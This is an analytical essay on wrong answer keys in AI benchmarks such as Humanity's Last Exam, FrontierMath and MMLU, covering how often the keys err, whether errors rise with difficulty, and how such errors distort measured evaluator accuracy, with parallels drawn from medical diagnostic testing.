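The 18% and 29% figures could both be accurate, even for the same questions. If a paper contradicts an official answer that most experts would still defend, the question adds to FutureHouse's figure but not to the organisers'. The 73% also includes faulty explanations and questions that the auditors could not settle, so it would fall if they recruited more specialists, even if nobody corrected any answer keys.

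Two of the audits can be compared more directly in biology. Zhai and colleagues judged 35–40% of the official answers wrong among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass their first stage. They do not report what share of the field's questions did not pass, but if it was 73%, as for the whole exam, then 26–29% of all biology and medicine answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's 29% for biology and chemistry. The two results are not independent, however. Zhai and colleagues cited FutureHouse's audit as a reason for their own, and both teams used AI models to look for errors, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

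## The correction of FrontierMath in 2026

FrontierMath had advantages that Humanity's Last Exam lacked. Code can check its answers exactly, and expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity before release. Epoch AI still found errors in 42% of the problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original set with a second version.

### How the estimate grew

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
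|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's cautious assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed in version 2 | 42% |

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews had found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate they considered comparable to ImageNet's. They promised more expert review and bigger bounties for reporting errors. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the launch estimate as 7%. Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but used 10% as a conservative figure.

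On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The finished review must therefore have added more problems than it cleared.

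Chance in the launch sample can't explain the gap. The smallest sample that gives an error rate of exactly 1 in 20 is 20 problems with one error. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain at most one error only about three times in 10,000. Even a sample of 15, where one error matches the 7% figure, would contain at most one error only about three times in 1,000.

Later additions to the set can't explain it either. A version from late November 2024 had 180 problems, and Tiers 1 to 3 eventually had 300. If only 5% of those 180 (nine problems) were faulty, 119 of the other 120 would have to be faulty to reach the total Epoch AI found in these tiers. The second reviewers almost certainly missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. They caught about one in eight if the launch problems had the same error rate as the whole set.

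### Reading a solution and solving the problem again

An invented problem shows how a competent reviewer can miss an error. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 4 or by 6? The author counts 250 multiples of 4 and 166 multiples of 6, subtracts the 41 multiples of 24 to avoid counting them twice, and gets 375. The numbers counted twice are actually the multiples of 12, so the author should have subtracted 83 and gotten 333. A reader who checks the solution line by line may well approve 375, because all the arithmetic is right.

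To catch this error, someone reading the author's solution has to doubt a plausible sentence. Someone who solves the problem without seeing that solution doesn't need to suspect anything, because they get 333, compare it with 375, and know that one of the two is wrong.

The AI-assisted review found many more errors than the earlier readers had, probably because by spring 2026 AI models could solve many of the problems and could try each one repeatedly. Few human reviewers can spend days re-solving a single problem.

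### What kinds of error they were

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The changelog gives only the number of errors, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed to the 42%. In 2025, Epoch AI counted a problem as erroneous if its wording was fatally ambiguous or if its answer key or verification script had a fault. If the 2026 review used the same definition, some of the 147 problems had scoring faults, and the key error rate was somewhat below 42%.

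Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three problems that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026, before the large review. One had a faulty grader that had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Another had a wording error. Epoch AI corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it.

The third was one of the public sample problems, and its wording was also wrong. Several models had given 281718171540, the right answer to the problem as written. Their agreement on a twelve-digit number was a good reason to suspect an error in the problem. The key was presumably the answer to the problem the author had meant to write.

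Exact answers did not prevent any of this, and roughly two in five of the specialists' problems needed correction or removal.

### The breakdown by tier

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Total with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 (41%) | 5 (1.7%) | 128 (43%) |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 (24%) | 7 (14%) | 19 (38%) |
| Whole set | 350 | 135 (39%) | 12 (3.4%) | 147 (42%) |

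The error rate was no higher in Tier 4, the research-level tier, than in Tiers 1–3, which is some evidence against a simple rise with difficulty. Epoch AI reviewed all 50 Tier 4 problems, so the 38% error rate for this set has no sampling error. But with only 50 problems, the underlying rate, which we would expect to see if similar authors wrote another batch, is uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 26% to 52%. The underlying rate in Tier 4 could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points below the rate in Tiers 1–3 to 10 points above it.

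Other differences between the tiers could hide an effect of difficulty. Tier 4 came several months later, so Epoch AI may have been better at checking problems by then. The 2026 review may also have missed more errors in Tier 4, because its problems are harder to solve again.

The difference in removals is much clearer. Epoch AI removed 37% of the faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 4% of those in Tiers 1–3. If the 12 removals had been chosen at random from the 350 problems, the chance of seven or more being in Tier 4 would have been less than one in a thousand. A likely reason for the difference is that research-level problems are harder to repair. If the author's argument fails, finding the right answer may take new research, and there may be no neat answer. In an easier problem, a missing condition or a slip in the last step is usually quick to fix.

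### A ceiling that may have been made of errors

The low estimates affected how Epoch AI interpreted the models' results. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Together, the runs solved 165 of the problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that those models would solve no more than 70% however many times they were rerun. It then put the error rate at 10% and concluded that the remaining 20% of problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

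If 43% of the private problems were faulty, the same share as in Tiers 1–3 overall, that would be about 124 problems, and 125 private problems had gone unsolved in every run. The close match is partly a coincidence, because models probably got credit on a few faulty problems and failed some sound ones. Still, errors could account for most of the problems that looked too hard.

Epoch AI also drew ten unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each another 100 times, but it solved none. This was reasonable evidence that more attempts would not help, but could not show why. If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model can try it any number of times without getting credit, however easy the problem is.

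### Scores on the two versions

Epoch AI reports that scores on version 2 are higher across the board and that the ranking of models is similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 was new in June, so a fair comparison of the two versions requires older models that took both.

| Model and tier | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
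| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 19 of 48 (40%) | 32 of 41 (78%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 152 of 290 (52%) | 250 of 285 (88%) |

These scores are for the private problems, and most of the counts are calculated from published percentages. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from October 2025, has the best-documented comparison because Epoch AI ran both tests. The earlier score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the later one is from Epoch AI's data file, as quoted in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

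The corrected problems may have contributed nothing to GPT-5 Pro's gain of seven points. The grader fix in January apparently gave it a seventh right answer, worth two points. Removing seven problems that it had not solved would add another two or three. The rest of the gain amounts to one more right answer, which a rerun could easily produce. GPT-5 Pro had two runs on version 1, one through OpenAI's web app and one through Epoch AI's testing software. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

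Test settings may also affect scores. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that they read and write) for each problem. Epoch AI had found that this raised GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 from 25% to 29%. The model had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so part of this small 4-point gain was probably luck.

GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, gained far more, but its scores come from several sources. The 40% for Tier 4 is from LLM Reference, which doesn't record who ran the test. The 52% for Tiers 1–3 is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The version 2 scores are from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which took them from a secondary leaderboard and gives margins of 6.5 points for Tier 4 and 1.9 points for Tiers 1–3.

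On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro's total rose by 13 right answers, although Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems. Even if the model failed all 12 before the corrections and solved all 12 afterwards, at least one of the extra right answers must have come from a rerun or different settings. If, more realistically, the model solved corrected problems about as often as unchanged ones, and its 19 original successes were all among the 29 unchanged problems, it would have solved about eight of the 12 corrected ones and scored 66%. The new version would then account for about 26 of the 38 points, and reruns or settings for the other 12. This split is very rough because there are so few problems.

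The corrections could explain the whole rise on Tiers 1–3, where the model gained 98 right answers and Epoch AI had corrected up to 123 of the private problems. The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the model had matched a faulty key. If it solved 88% of the roughly 162 unchanged problems in both tests, those would make up 142 of its 152 original successes. The other ten would be faulty problems on which it still got credit, about 8% of all the faulty ones. Such a low rate makes sense when the answers are too large to guess.

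The two models probably gained such different amounts on Tier 4 because correcting a key raises a model's score only if the model can solve the problem, and GPT-5 Pro could solve few Tier 4 problems. The errors had therefore hidden much of the gap between the models, which grew from 27 points to 58 after the correction. Their ranking did not change.

### How many errors remain

By 17 November 2026, the changelog for version 2 listed no further corrections, which could mean that few errors remained or that nobody had looked for more. Newer models' scores are better evidence of whether errors remained. LLM Reference quotes Epoch AI's September result for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems, so if any of those problems still had a wrong key, the model gave the same wrong answer.

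OpenAI has had access to the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so the model may have learned some of the official answers. An earlier model's results show little sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. A model that had learned the answers would tend to do better on the 28, though the difference could be due to chance.

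Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% on version 2. At most two or three Tier 4 keys can therefore be wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys. Most of those keys are unchanged from version 1, so the AI-assisted review can't have moved them towards the answers that models tend to give. The review probably missed few errors in Tier 4, so the 38% is likely to be close to the full count.

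## Do errors rise with difficulty?

Published error rates seem to climb steeply with difficulty. They are about 3% for older sets of everyday pictures, reviews and sounds, and 6% for a broad exam with questions from school to professional level. For biology and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam, they are 18% or 29%, depending on the audit, and for FrontierMath, 42%. But the auditors counted different things, and the sets differ in much more than difficulty.

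### Comparing one set with another

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged items whose labels were unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches.

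Simpler sets generally had fewer errors, but so did sets whose builders had labelled them more carefully. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairer comparison, because both consist of tiny photographs, but the first has ten broad classes and the second has a hundred finer ones. Their error rates were 0.54% and 5.85%. The workers also checked eight times as many pictures from CIFAR-100, because the program flagged more of them. That probably doesn't explain the gap, since Guo used about 50 human votes per picture and found only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong. The comparison is decent evidence that people make more mistakes when the distinctions are finer.

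*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2025) audited MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources. Fourteen experts examined 100 random questions from each subject, a sample called MMLU-Redux, and looked for the original source where they could. Based on this sample, the paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error.

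These figures don't share a scale. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs alone have at least five error rates, the first three of which come from the work of Northcutt and colleagues:

| Who checked, and what counted as wrong | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers, who saw only images that a program had flagged | 6% |
| Experts, who also saw a sample of the other images | almost 20% |
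| The same experts, if an image that shows the labelled object beside another one counts as correct | about 9% |
| Volkov and colleagues' relabelling | 11.1% |
| The ReaL relabelling | 15.7% |

The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers spent five. A more thorough check tripled the measured error rate, and a narrower definition of error then halved it, even though the photographs and their labels stayed the same.

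MMLU's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 1.4% of its questions, the keyed option is wrong and another is right, and in another 0.6% no option is right. The other faulty questions are unclear or have several right answers. MMLU's rate of wrong answers is therefore about 2%, compared with the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found among multi-step physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Different definitions can't explain an eightfold gap, and differences in audit effort probably can't either. Expert-level sets almost certainly have more wrong answers. But Humanity's Last Exam also selected questions that models failed, used five-minute reviews and consisted of newly written questions, so the comparison doesn't show that difficulty is the reason.

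### Comparing levels within MMLU

Comparisons within one set are stronger because the same auditors applied the same definition throughout. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, matched the MMLU-Redux verdicts to 5,984 questions. They found errors in 4.7% of the questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and in 7.0% of the rest. However, this split is by subject, so it is only weak evidence about difficulty. About a fifth of the errors in the non-STEM group are in virology, which MMLU's designers placed there.

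MMLU's subject names are a better guide, because many of them include a level that was set before any model took the test. In Gema and colleagues' counts for each subject, the error rate is 2.2% for the 14 high-school subjects, 5.8% for the six college subjects and 7.3% for the four professional ones. But chemistry accounts for 25 of the 35 errors at college level, and law for 18 of the 29 at professional level. Without those two subjects, the college rate is 2.0% and the professional rate is 3.7%.

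Five subjects appear at both high-school and college level, with 100 questions checked at each:

| Subject | Errors, high school | Errors, college |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 25 |
| Computer science | 0 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 |
| Physics | 3 | 0 |

Errors rise with level in two subjects, fall in two and stay the same in one. Only the difference in chemistry is too large to attribute to chance, and the difficulty of the material does not seem to have caused it. When a question ran over several lines in the source, careless copying often turned part of it into option A and dropped option D. Other keys differ from the source for no known reason. In law, the main problem was questions that did not specify a jurisdiction. Virology had the highest error rate, 57%, and many of its wrong keys belong to simple questions, such as one asking what a disease that spreads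 around the world is called.

MMLU is a weak test of whether experts make more mistakes when they write harder questions, because its builders copied existing questions. A college question is not much harder to copy than a high-school one, but writing a new question and deriving its answer is harder at research level.

The auditors may also have missed more errors at the higher levels, since 14 people can't include a specialist in each of 57 subjects. Their own mistakes also matter where errors are rare. Vendrow and colleagues independently reviewed 100 of the same high-school mathematics questions and disagreed with MMLU-Redux about one. They say an expert had replaced a right answer to that question with a wrong one. It was probably the only question counted as an error in the table's high-school mathematics entry.

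FrontierMath's problems are much harder, but their error rate does not rise with difficulty either. Errors occur in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

### How a wrong key makes a question look hard

Errors rise much more clearly with observed difficulty. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question from the answers of 1,000 open models. On their scale, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of giving the official answer. The models' abilities run from about −2 to 3. Questions with errors had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others.

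This gap is large, but the reasoning behind it is circular, because a wrong key by itself makes a question look hard. Paquin and Jain themselves say this is the result one would expect from incorrect keys.

Wrong answer keys can make a whole subject look harder than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology and 75% on professional law, so virology looked harder. On the questions without errors, it scored 91% on virology and 77% on law.

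The audit by Yuan and colleagues has the same problem, as do other studies that start from models' failures. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), which uses questions from two professional finance qualifications, all 17 models failed 188 questions, and 141 (75%) of these lacked context that a solver needs. Of the 188 questions, 79 came from the second of the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and only 22 from the third. Second-level questions come in groups that share a case, so copying them one at a time probably lost the context. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which builds test questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, measures difficulty by how many of 12 models miss a question, but warns that this number may reflect ambiguity or disagreement between sources.

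*BenchMarker* (2026) partly avoids the problem because its AI judges look for badly written questions by reading them rather than by starting from models' failures. In AQUA, a set of algebra problems, questions with at least two writing flaws had an average difficulty of 0.24, compared with −0.25 for the rest. But bad writing can itself make a question harder, so this doesn't show that writers are more careless with hard material. A writing flaw also doesn't necessarily make the answer key wrong.

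The circular effect is weaker for some kinds of key error. In professional law and formal logic, leading models matched the key about as often on MMLU's faulty questions as on its sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the keys. A simpler explanation is that models can match many of these keys by answering correctly. Most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) have several right answers, and the key is presumably one of them.

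An audit can reintroduce the same circularity if it checks only what models get wrong. From a sample of ImageNet images checked by experts, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the errors were in images the program had not flagged. If the team had checked only the flagged images, every known error would have been in an image whose label a model had scored as unlikely.

The link between difficulty and errors may still be real, but it would show up in the data even if experts made no more mistakes on harder questions than on easier ones.

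### The failures that remain on easy sets

Vendrow and colleagues reviewed older benchmarks, including six mathematics sets that range from one-step arithmetic to high-school level. They counted the defective questions in each set and calculated what share of the models' failures came from those defects.

| Set | Questions sampled | Defective | Share of failures due to defects |
|---|---|---|---|
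| SingleOp (one operation) | 159 | 9 (6%) | 90% |
| SingleEq (one equation) | 109 | 9 (8%) | 93% |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 174 | 6 (3%) | 89% |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 300 | 30 (10%) | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 300 | 27 (9%) | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 (0.7%) | 5% |

The last column falls from about 90% to 5% mostly because the models made almost no real mistakes on the easiest sets but many on the high-school set. The drop is therefore weak evidence that answer-key errors become rarer as questions get harder.

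The share of defective questions is the relevant figure, and it shows no steady trend. The counts are minimums, because the team inspected only questions that at least one model had missed. But this can't explain why the hardest set has the lowest rate. Models missed more of its questions than of any other set's, so the team inspected more of them. A likelier reason is that the sets came from different writers. (Counts also vary within a single set. Truong and colleagues found key errors in only about 2% of the GSM8K questions they inspected.)

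### What a decisive study would need

A fair test needs random samples from each band of rated difficulty in an unscreened set, with a similar mix of subjects in each band. People who did not write the questions should rate their difficulty before anyone compares answers with the key. Specialists should solve each question without seeing the key or any model's answer, and settle any disagreement by adjudication.

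If auditors spend an hour on every question, they will catch most errors in the easy band and few in the hard one. The study therefore has to measure how many errors they miss, which it can do by planting known errors in every band. Suppose the auditors report errors in 10% of both easy and hard questions, and never object to a right key. If they catch 90% of the planted errors in the easy band but only 40% in the hard band, the true error rates are about 11% and 25%. The planted errors should be mistakes that question writers made and later corrected, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

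The amount of work depends on how large a rise in the error rate the researchers want to detect. They need about 435 questions in each difficulty band for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. If a hard question takes ten hours to solve, the hard band alone would take more than 4,000 hours. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 questions per band, or 600 hours for the hard one.

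No published study appears to meet all these conditions. MMLU-Redux comes closest, because it sampled questions at random, checked the same number in each subject and did not select for questions that models got wrong. But its experts saw the answer keys, nobody measured how many errors they missed, and most of the questions were copies.

Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, would be a good place to start. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses a cleaned version with 4,181 problems in ten difficulty tiers. Most of the ratings come from an online community of contest mathematicians, and a model supplied the missing ones. Comparing the tiers before and after cleaning would show whether the cleaning removed more of the harder problems. The comparison would miss any problem that was kept with a corrected answer key, and the top tier has only 15 problems left, so a proper audit would still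 be necessary.

### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that answer keys are wrong more often on questions that models fail, and that strictly selecting for such questions concentrates these errors. Of the ImageNet photographs on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Human review can undo this effect, as it probably did for ImageNet-A, which does not have a raised rate of wrong labels.

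The evidence on whether errors rise with rated difficulty is mixed. The comparison between the two CIFAR datasets supports a rise. MMLU's levels also show a rise, but it depends on two subjects with copying and wording problems. FrontierMath's tiers show none. All three comparisons probably understate any real rise, because auditors are likely to miss more errors in harder material and none of these audits measured how many they missed. Nobody has shown that harder questions written by experts contain more mistakes, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

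It is also unclear how much of the high error rate in expert-level sets comes from question writers and reviewers, and how much from screening. Models did better on the repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the exam as a whole. This suggests that many of the faults were in easier questions that the screen had kept, but the repairs may also have made those questions easier.

A better test may be possible if the exam's organisers kept the questions that the screen rejected. Specialists could rate the difficulty and audit the answer keys of random samples of both the rejected questions and those that passed. That would show how common wrong keys were before the screen, and whether they were already more common among the harder questions.

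## How wrong keys distort measured evaluator accuracy

Audits of some expert-level sets have found wrong answer keys for a quarter or more of the questions. Errors on that scale can put an evaluator's measured accuracy tens of percentage points away from its true accuracy. The size and direction of the gap depend on whether the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys.

### Verdicts of right or wrong

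Suppose an evaluator judges one proposed answer per question as either "right" or "wrong". Let a be the evaluator's true accuracy and e the key error rate, and assume that every key error reverses the expected verdict. Assume also that the evaluator's errors are independent of the key's, so the evaluator is as likely to err on a question with a wrong key as on any other.

The evaluator can agree with the key because both are right, which happens on a share a(1−e) of the questions. It can also agree because both are wrong, on a share (1−a)e, since two wrong verdicts are always the same when only two verdicts exist. Measured accuracy is therefore

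m = a(1−e) + (1−a)e.

Here are three bands of difficulty, with invented but plausible inputs:

| Band | True accuracy (a) | Key error rate (e) | Measured accuracy (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 1% | 97% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| Hard | 80% | 30% | 62% |

The evaluator's true accuracy falls by 18 points from the easy band to the hard one, but its measured accuracy falls by 35. An evaluator whose true accuracy was 98% in every band would still have a measured accuracy of only 69% in the hard one. A steep fall in measured accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is worse at hard questions.

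(In practice, a wrong key reverses the expected verdict only if the proposed answer is the right one or the one in the key. If that holds for 60% of the proposed answers to questions with wrong keys, a key error rate of 30% reverses only 18% of the expected verdicts, and e in the formula should be 18%.)

Wrong keys also make good and bad evaluators look more alike. The formula is equivalent to m = e + (1−2e)a, so the measured gap between two evaluators is 1−2e times the true gap. When e is 30%, evaluators with true accuracies of 95% and 80% have measured accuracies of 68% and 62%. When e is 50%, every evaluator has a measured accuracy of 50%.

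Adding questions doesn't correct the error caused by wrong keys. In the hard band, where measured accuracy is 62% and true accuracy is 80%, the 95% interval is about ±10 points with 100 questions, ±3 with 1,000, and ±1 with 10,000. The interval narrows around 62%, so larger tests make the wrong figure look more certain.

### Short answers

The formula changes if the test-taker has to supply an answer, such as a number. Two different mistakes rarely produce the same answer, so wrong answers almost never match a wrong key, and m is close to a(1−e). In the hard band, m is 56% instead of 62%. The gap between two test-takers shrinks only by the factor 1−e, so true accuracies of 95% and 80% are measured as about 67% and 56%.

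Multiple choice falls in between. With four options and random mistakes, two wrong answers match a third of the time, and the evaluator's measured accuracy in the hard band is 58%.

A more general formula covers all of these cases. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study AI judges that stand in for human markers. They let s be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a test-taker's true accuracy is a, the judge accepts a share

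m = sa + α(1−a).

An answer key with errors has the same effect as a judge who sometimes misgrades. A correct answer is marked correct with probability s, and a wrong answer is marked correct with probability α. If a fraction e of the key's entries are wrong, then s is 1−e and α is e for right-or-wrong verdicts, while α is close to zero for short answers. The measured accuracy gap between two test-takers is the true gap multiplied by s−α.

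Choi and colleagues also show that a judge's high accuracy can mean little. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, 84% of its verdicts were correct. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well.

### When the evaluator and the key share errors

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is often wrong. Let j be the share of questions on which the evaluator and the key are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share (1−a−j) + (e−j). Measured accuracy is everything else:

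m = a − e + 2j.

With independent errors, j is (1−a)e, and this reduces to the first formula. Here are three evaluators tested on a set with a key error rate of 30%:

| Evaluator | True accuracy | Shared errors (j) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Errs independently of the key | 80% | 6% | 62% |
| Agrees with every wrong key, right on 90% of the rest | 63% | 30% | 93% |

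The worst evaluator gets the best score, 23 points above one that never errs.

Under the formula, measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy if the evaluator repeats more than half of the key's errors, and falls below it if the evaluator repeats fewer than half.

If j is unknown, a score may only narrow true accuracy to a wide range. With a measured accuracy of 62% and a key error rate of 30%, true accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. A higher score can narrow this range. An evaluator that scores 93% disagrees with the key on only 7% of the questions, so it must agree with at least 23 of every 30 wrong keys, and its true accuracy is between 63% and 77%. If the key error rate really is 30%, any score well above 70% is a sign that the evaluator shares the key's errors, not that it is skilled.

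### Why shared errors are plausible

Question writers and model developers draw on many of the same textbooks, papers and websites. An error in one of those sources can end up in both the answer key and the evaluator, as probably happened with the ampoule question in Humanity's Last Exam.

Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU's 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they had picked the same option 60% of the time on average, whereas random mistakes would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random mistakes. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

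Wrong keys probably inflate these figures. In 1.4% of MMLU's questions, the key is wrong and another option is right, so two good models that both pick the right option count as making the same mistake. Suppose two strong models are both marked wrong on 7% of the questions, including all of that 1.4%. A fifth of their joint "mistakes" are then right answers. Without those, an agreement rate of 60% would fall to 50%, still well above a third.

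*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model, so polling several models did not remove the errors they shared.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when the key contains such errors. They used one model's answers as the key and scored the others against it. Weaker models scored above their true accuracy, especially those from the same company as that model, and stronger models scored below theirs. The weaker models gained because they often gave the same wrong answers as the model that served as the key. Independent errors would have lowered the score of every model that does better than guessing.

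The same problem can arise with human labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from an AI classifier and once without. The classifier had learned from a public archive's labels, which also served as the answer key. By that key, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

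One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels. Of the 25 images the archive listed as healthy, they judged five to show arthritis and 14 to be indeterminate. A student who agreed with the classifier that one of those five was healthy would have gained a point for repeating its error. On the 27 images the panel could classify, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

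This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The second comparison uses about half as many images, so it is less likely to detect a real gain. The panel members also disagreed a lot before they discussed the cases. The 23 indeterminate images are a separate problem, because an evaluator has no true accuracy on a question with no single defensible answer. Researchers have to drop such questions or choose a rule for scoring them, and Baltay and colleagues found that the choice affected their conclusions about whether students relied on the AI too much.

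A failure screen removes the wrong keys that its models match, so shared errors are probably rarer in screened sets and may be much more common in unscreened ones. In Humanity's Last Exam, a screened set, models had matched only 8% to 20% of the original answers on the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired. The extreme case may be a model that has learned a test's answers. One such reward model (a model that scores answers during training) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys detected in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared with 38% for its peers.

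### Correcting for a known error rate

If errors are independent and e is below 50%, the first formula can be solved for true accuracy:

a = (m−e) / (1−2e).

With m = 62% and e = 30%, this gives 80%, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to e:

| Assumed key error rate | True accuracy inferred from m = 62% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 70% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 35% | 90% |
| 38% | 100% |
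| 40% | 110% (impossible) |

Nobody knows the key error rate of an expert-level question set to within five percentage points. Two audits of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam found error rates of 18% and 29%. A measured accuracy of 62% would imply a true accuracy of 69% at the first rate and 79% at the second. Epoch AI first estimated an error rate of about 5% for FrontierMath, then later found errors in 42% of its problems.

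A small audit doesn't solve this. Suppose specialists determine the correct answers to 100 random hard questions and find that 30 of the keys are wrong. The 95% interval for e runs from 21% to 39%, so the inferred true accuracy could be anything from 71% to more than 100%. Scoring the evaluator on only those 100 questions, using the corrected keys, would be better. For an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80%, the score would have a margin of error of about eight points either way and would need no correction.

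Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI judges. They compared using human labels to estimate and correct for a judge's error rates with using them to check the answers directly. Even under favourable assumptions, correcting the judge needed fewer labels than checking directly for only six of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a set of questions with images. They also show that running the judge on more answers can't remove the uncertainty about its error rates.

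The correction makes the accuracy estimate worse when the evaluator shares the key's errors. For the evaluator that agreed with every wrong key, the formula turns a measured 93% into 158%, which is clearly impossible. If the evaluator had repeated only some of the errors, the formula could have given a believable number that was still far too high.

### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem decades before language-model benchmarks existed. They usually judge a new diagnostic test against an established reference test, which makes mistakes of its own. In 1966 Gart and Buck worked out how known errors in the reference affect the new test's apparent error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, summarise the result as follows: if researchers treat an imperfect reference as perfect, and the errors are independent,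 they overestimate the new test's errors. In Hui and Walter's example, which resembles AI evaluation, a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

Medical tests need two accuracy figures because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Gart and Buck's correction recovers both if the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, similarly adjusted the share of positive tests to estimate a disease's prevalence. Their formula has the same form as the correction for measured accuracy, with prevalence in place of *a*.

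In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested the Gart and Buck correction on simulated patients. It worked well when errors were independent, although it could give impossible values for very rare or very common conditions. It failed when errors were dependent.

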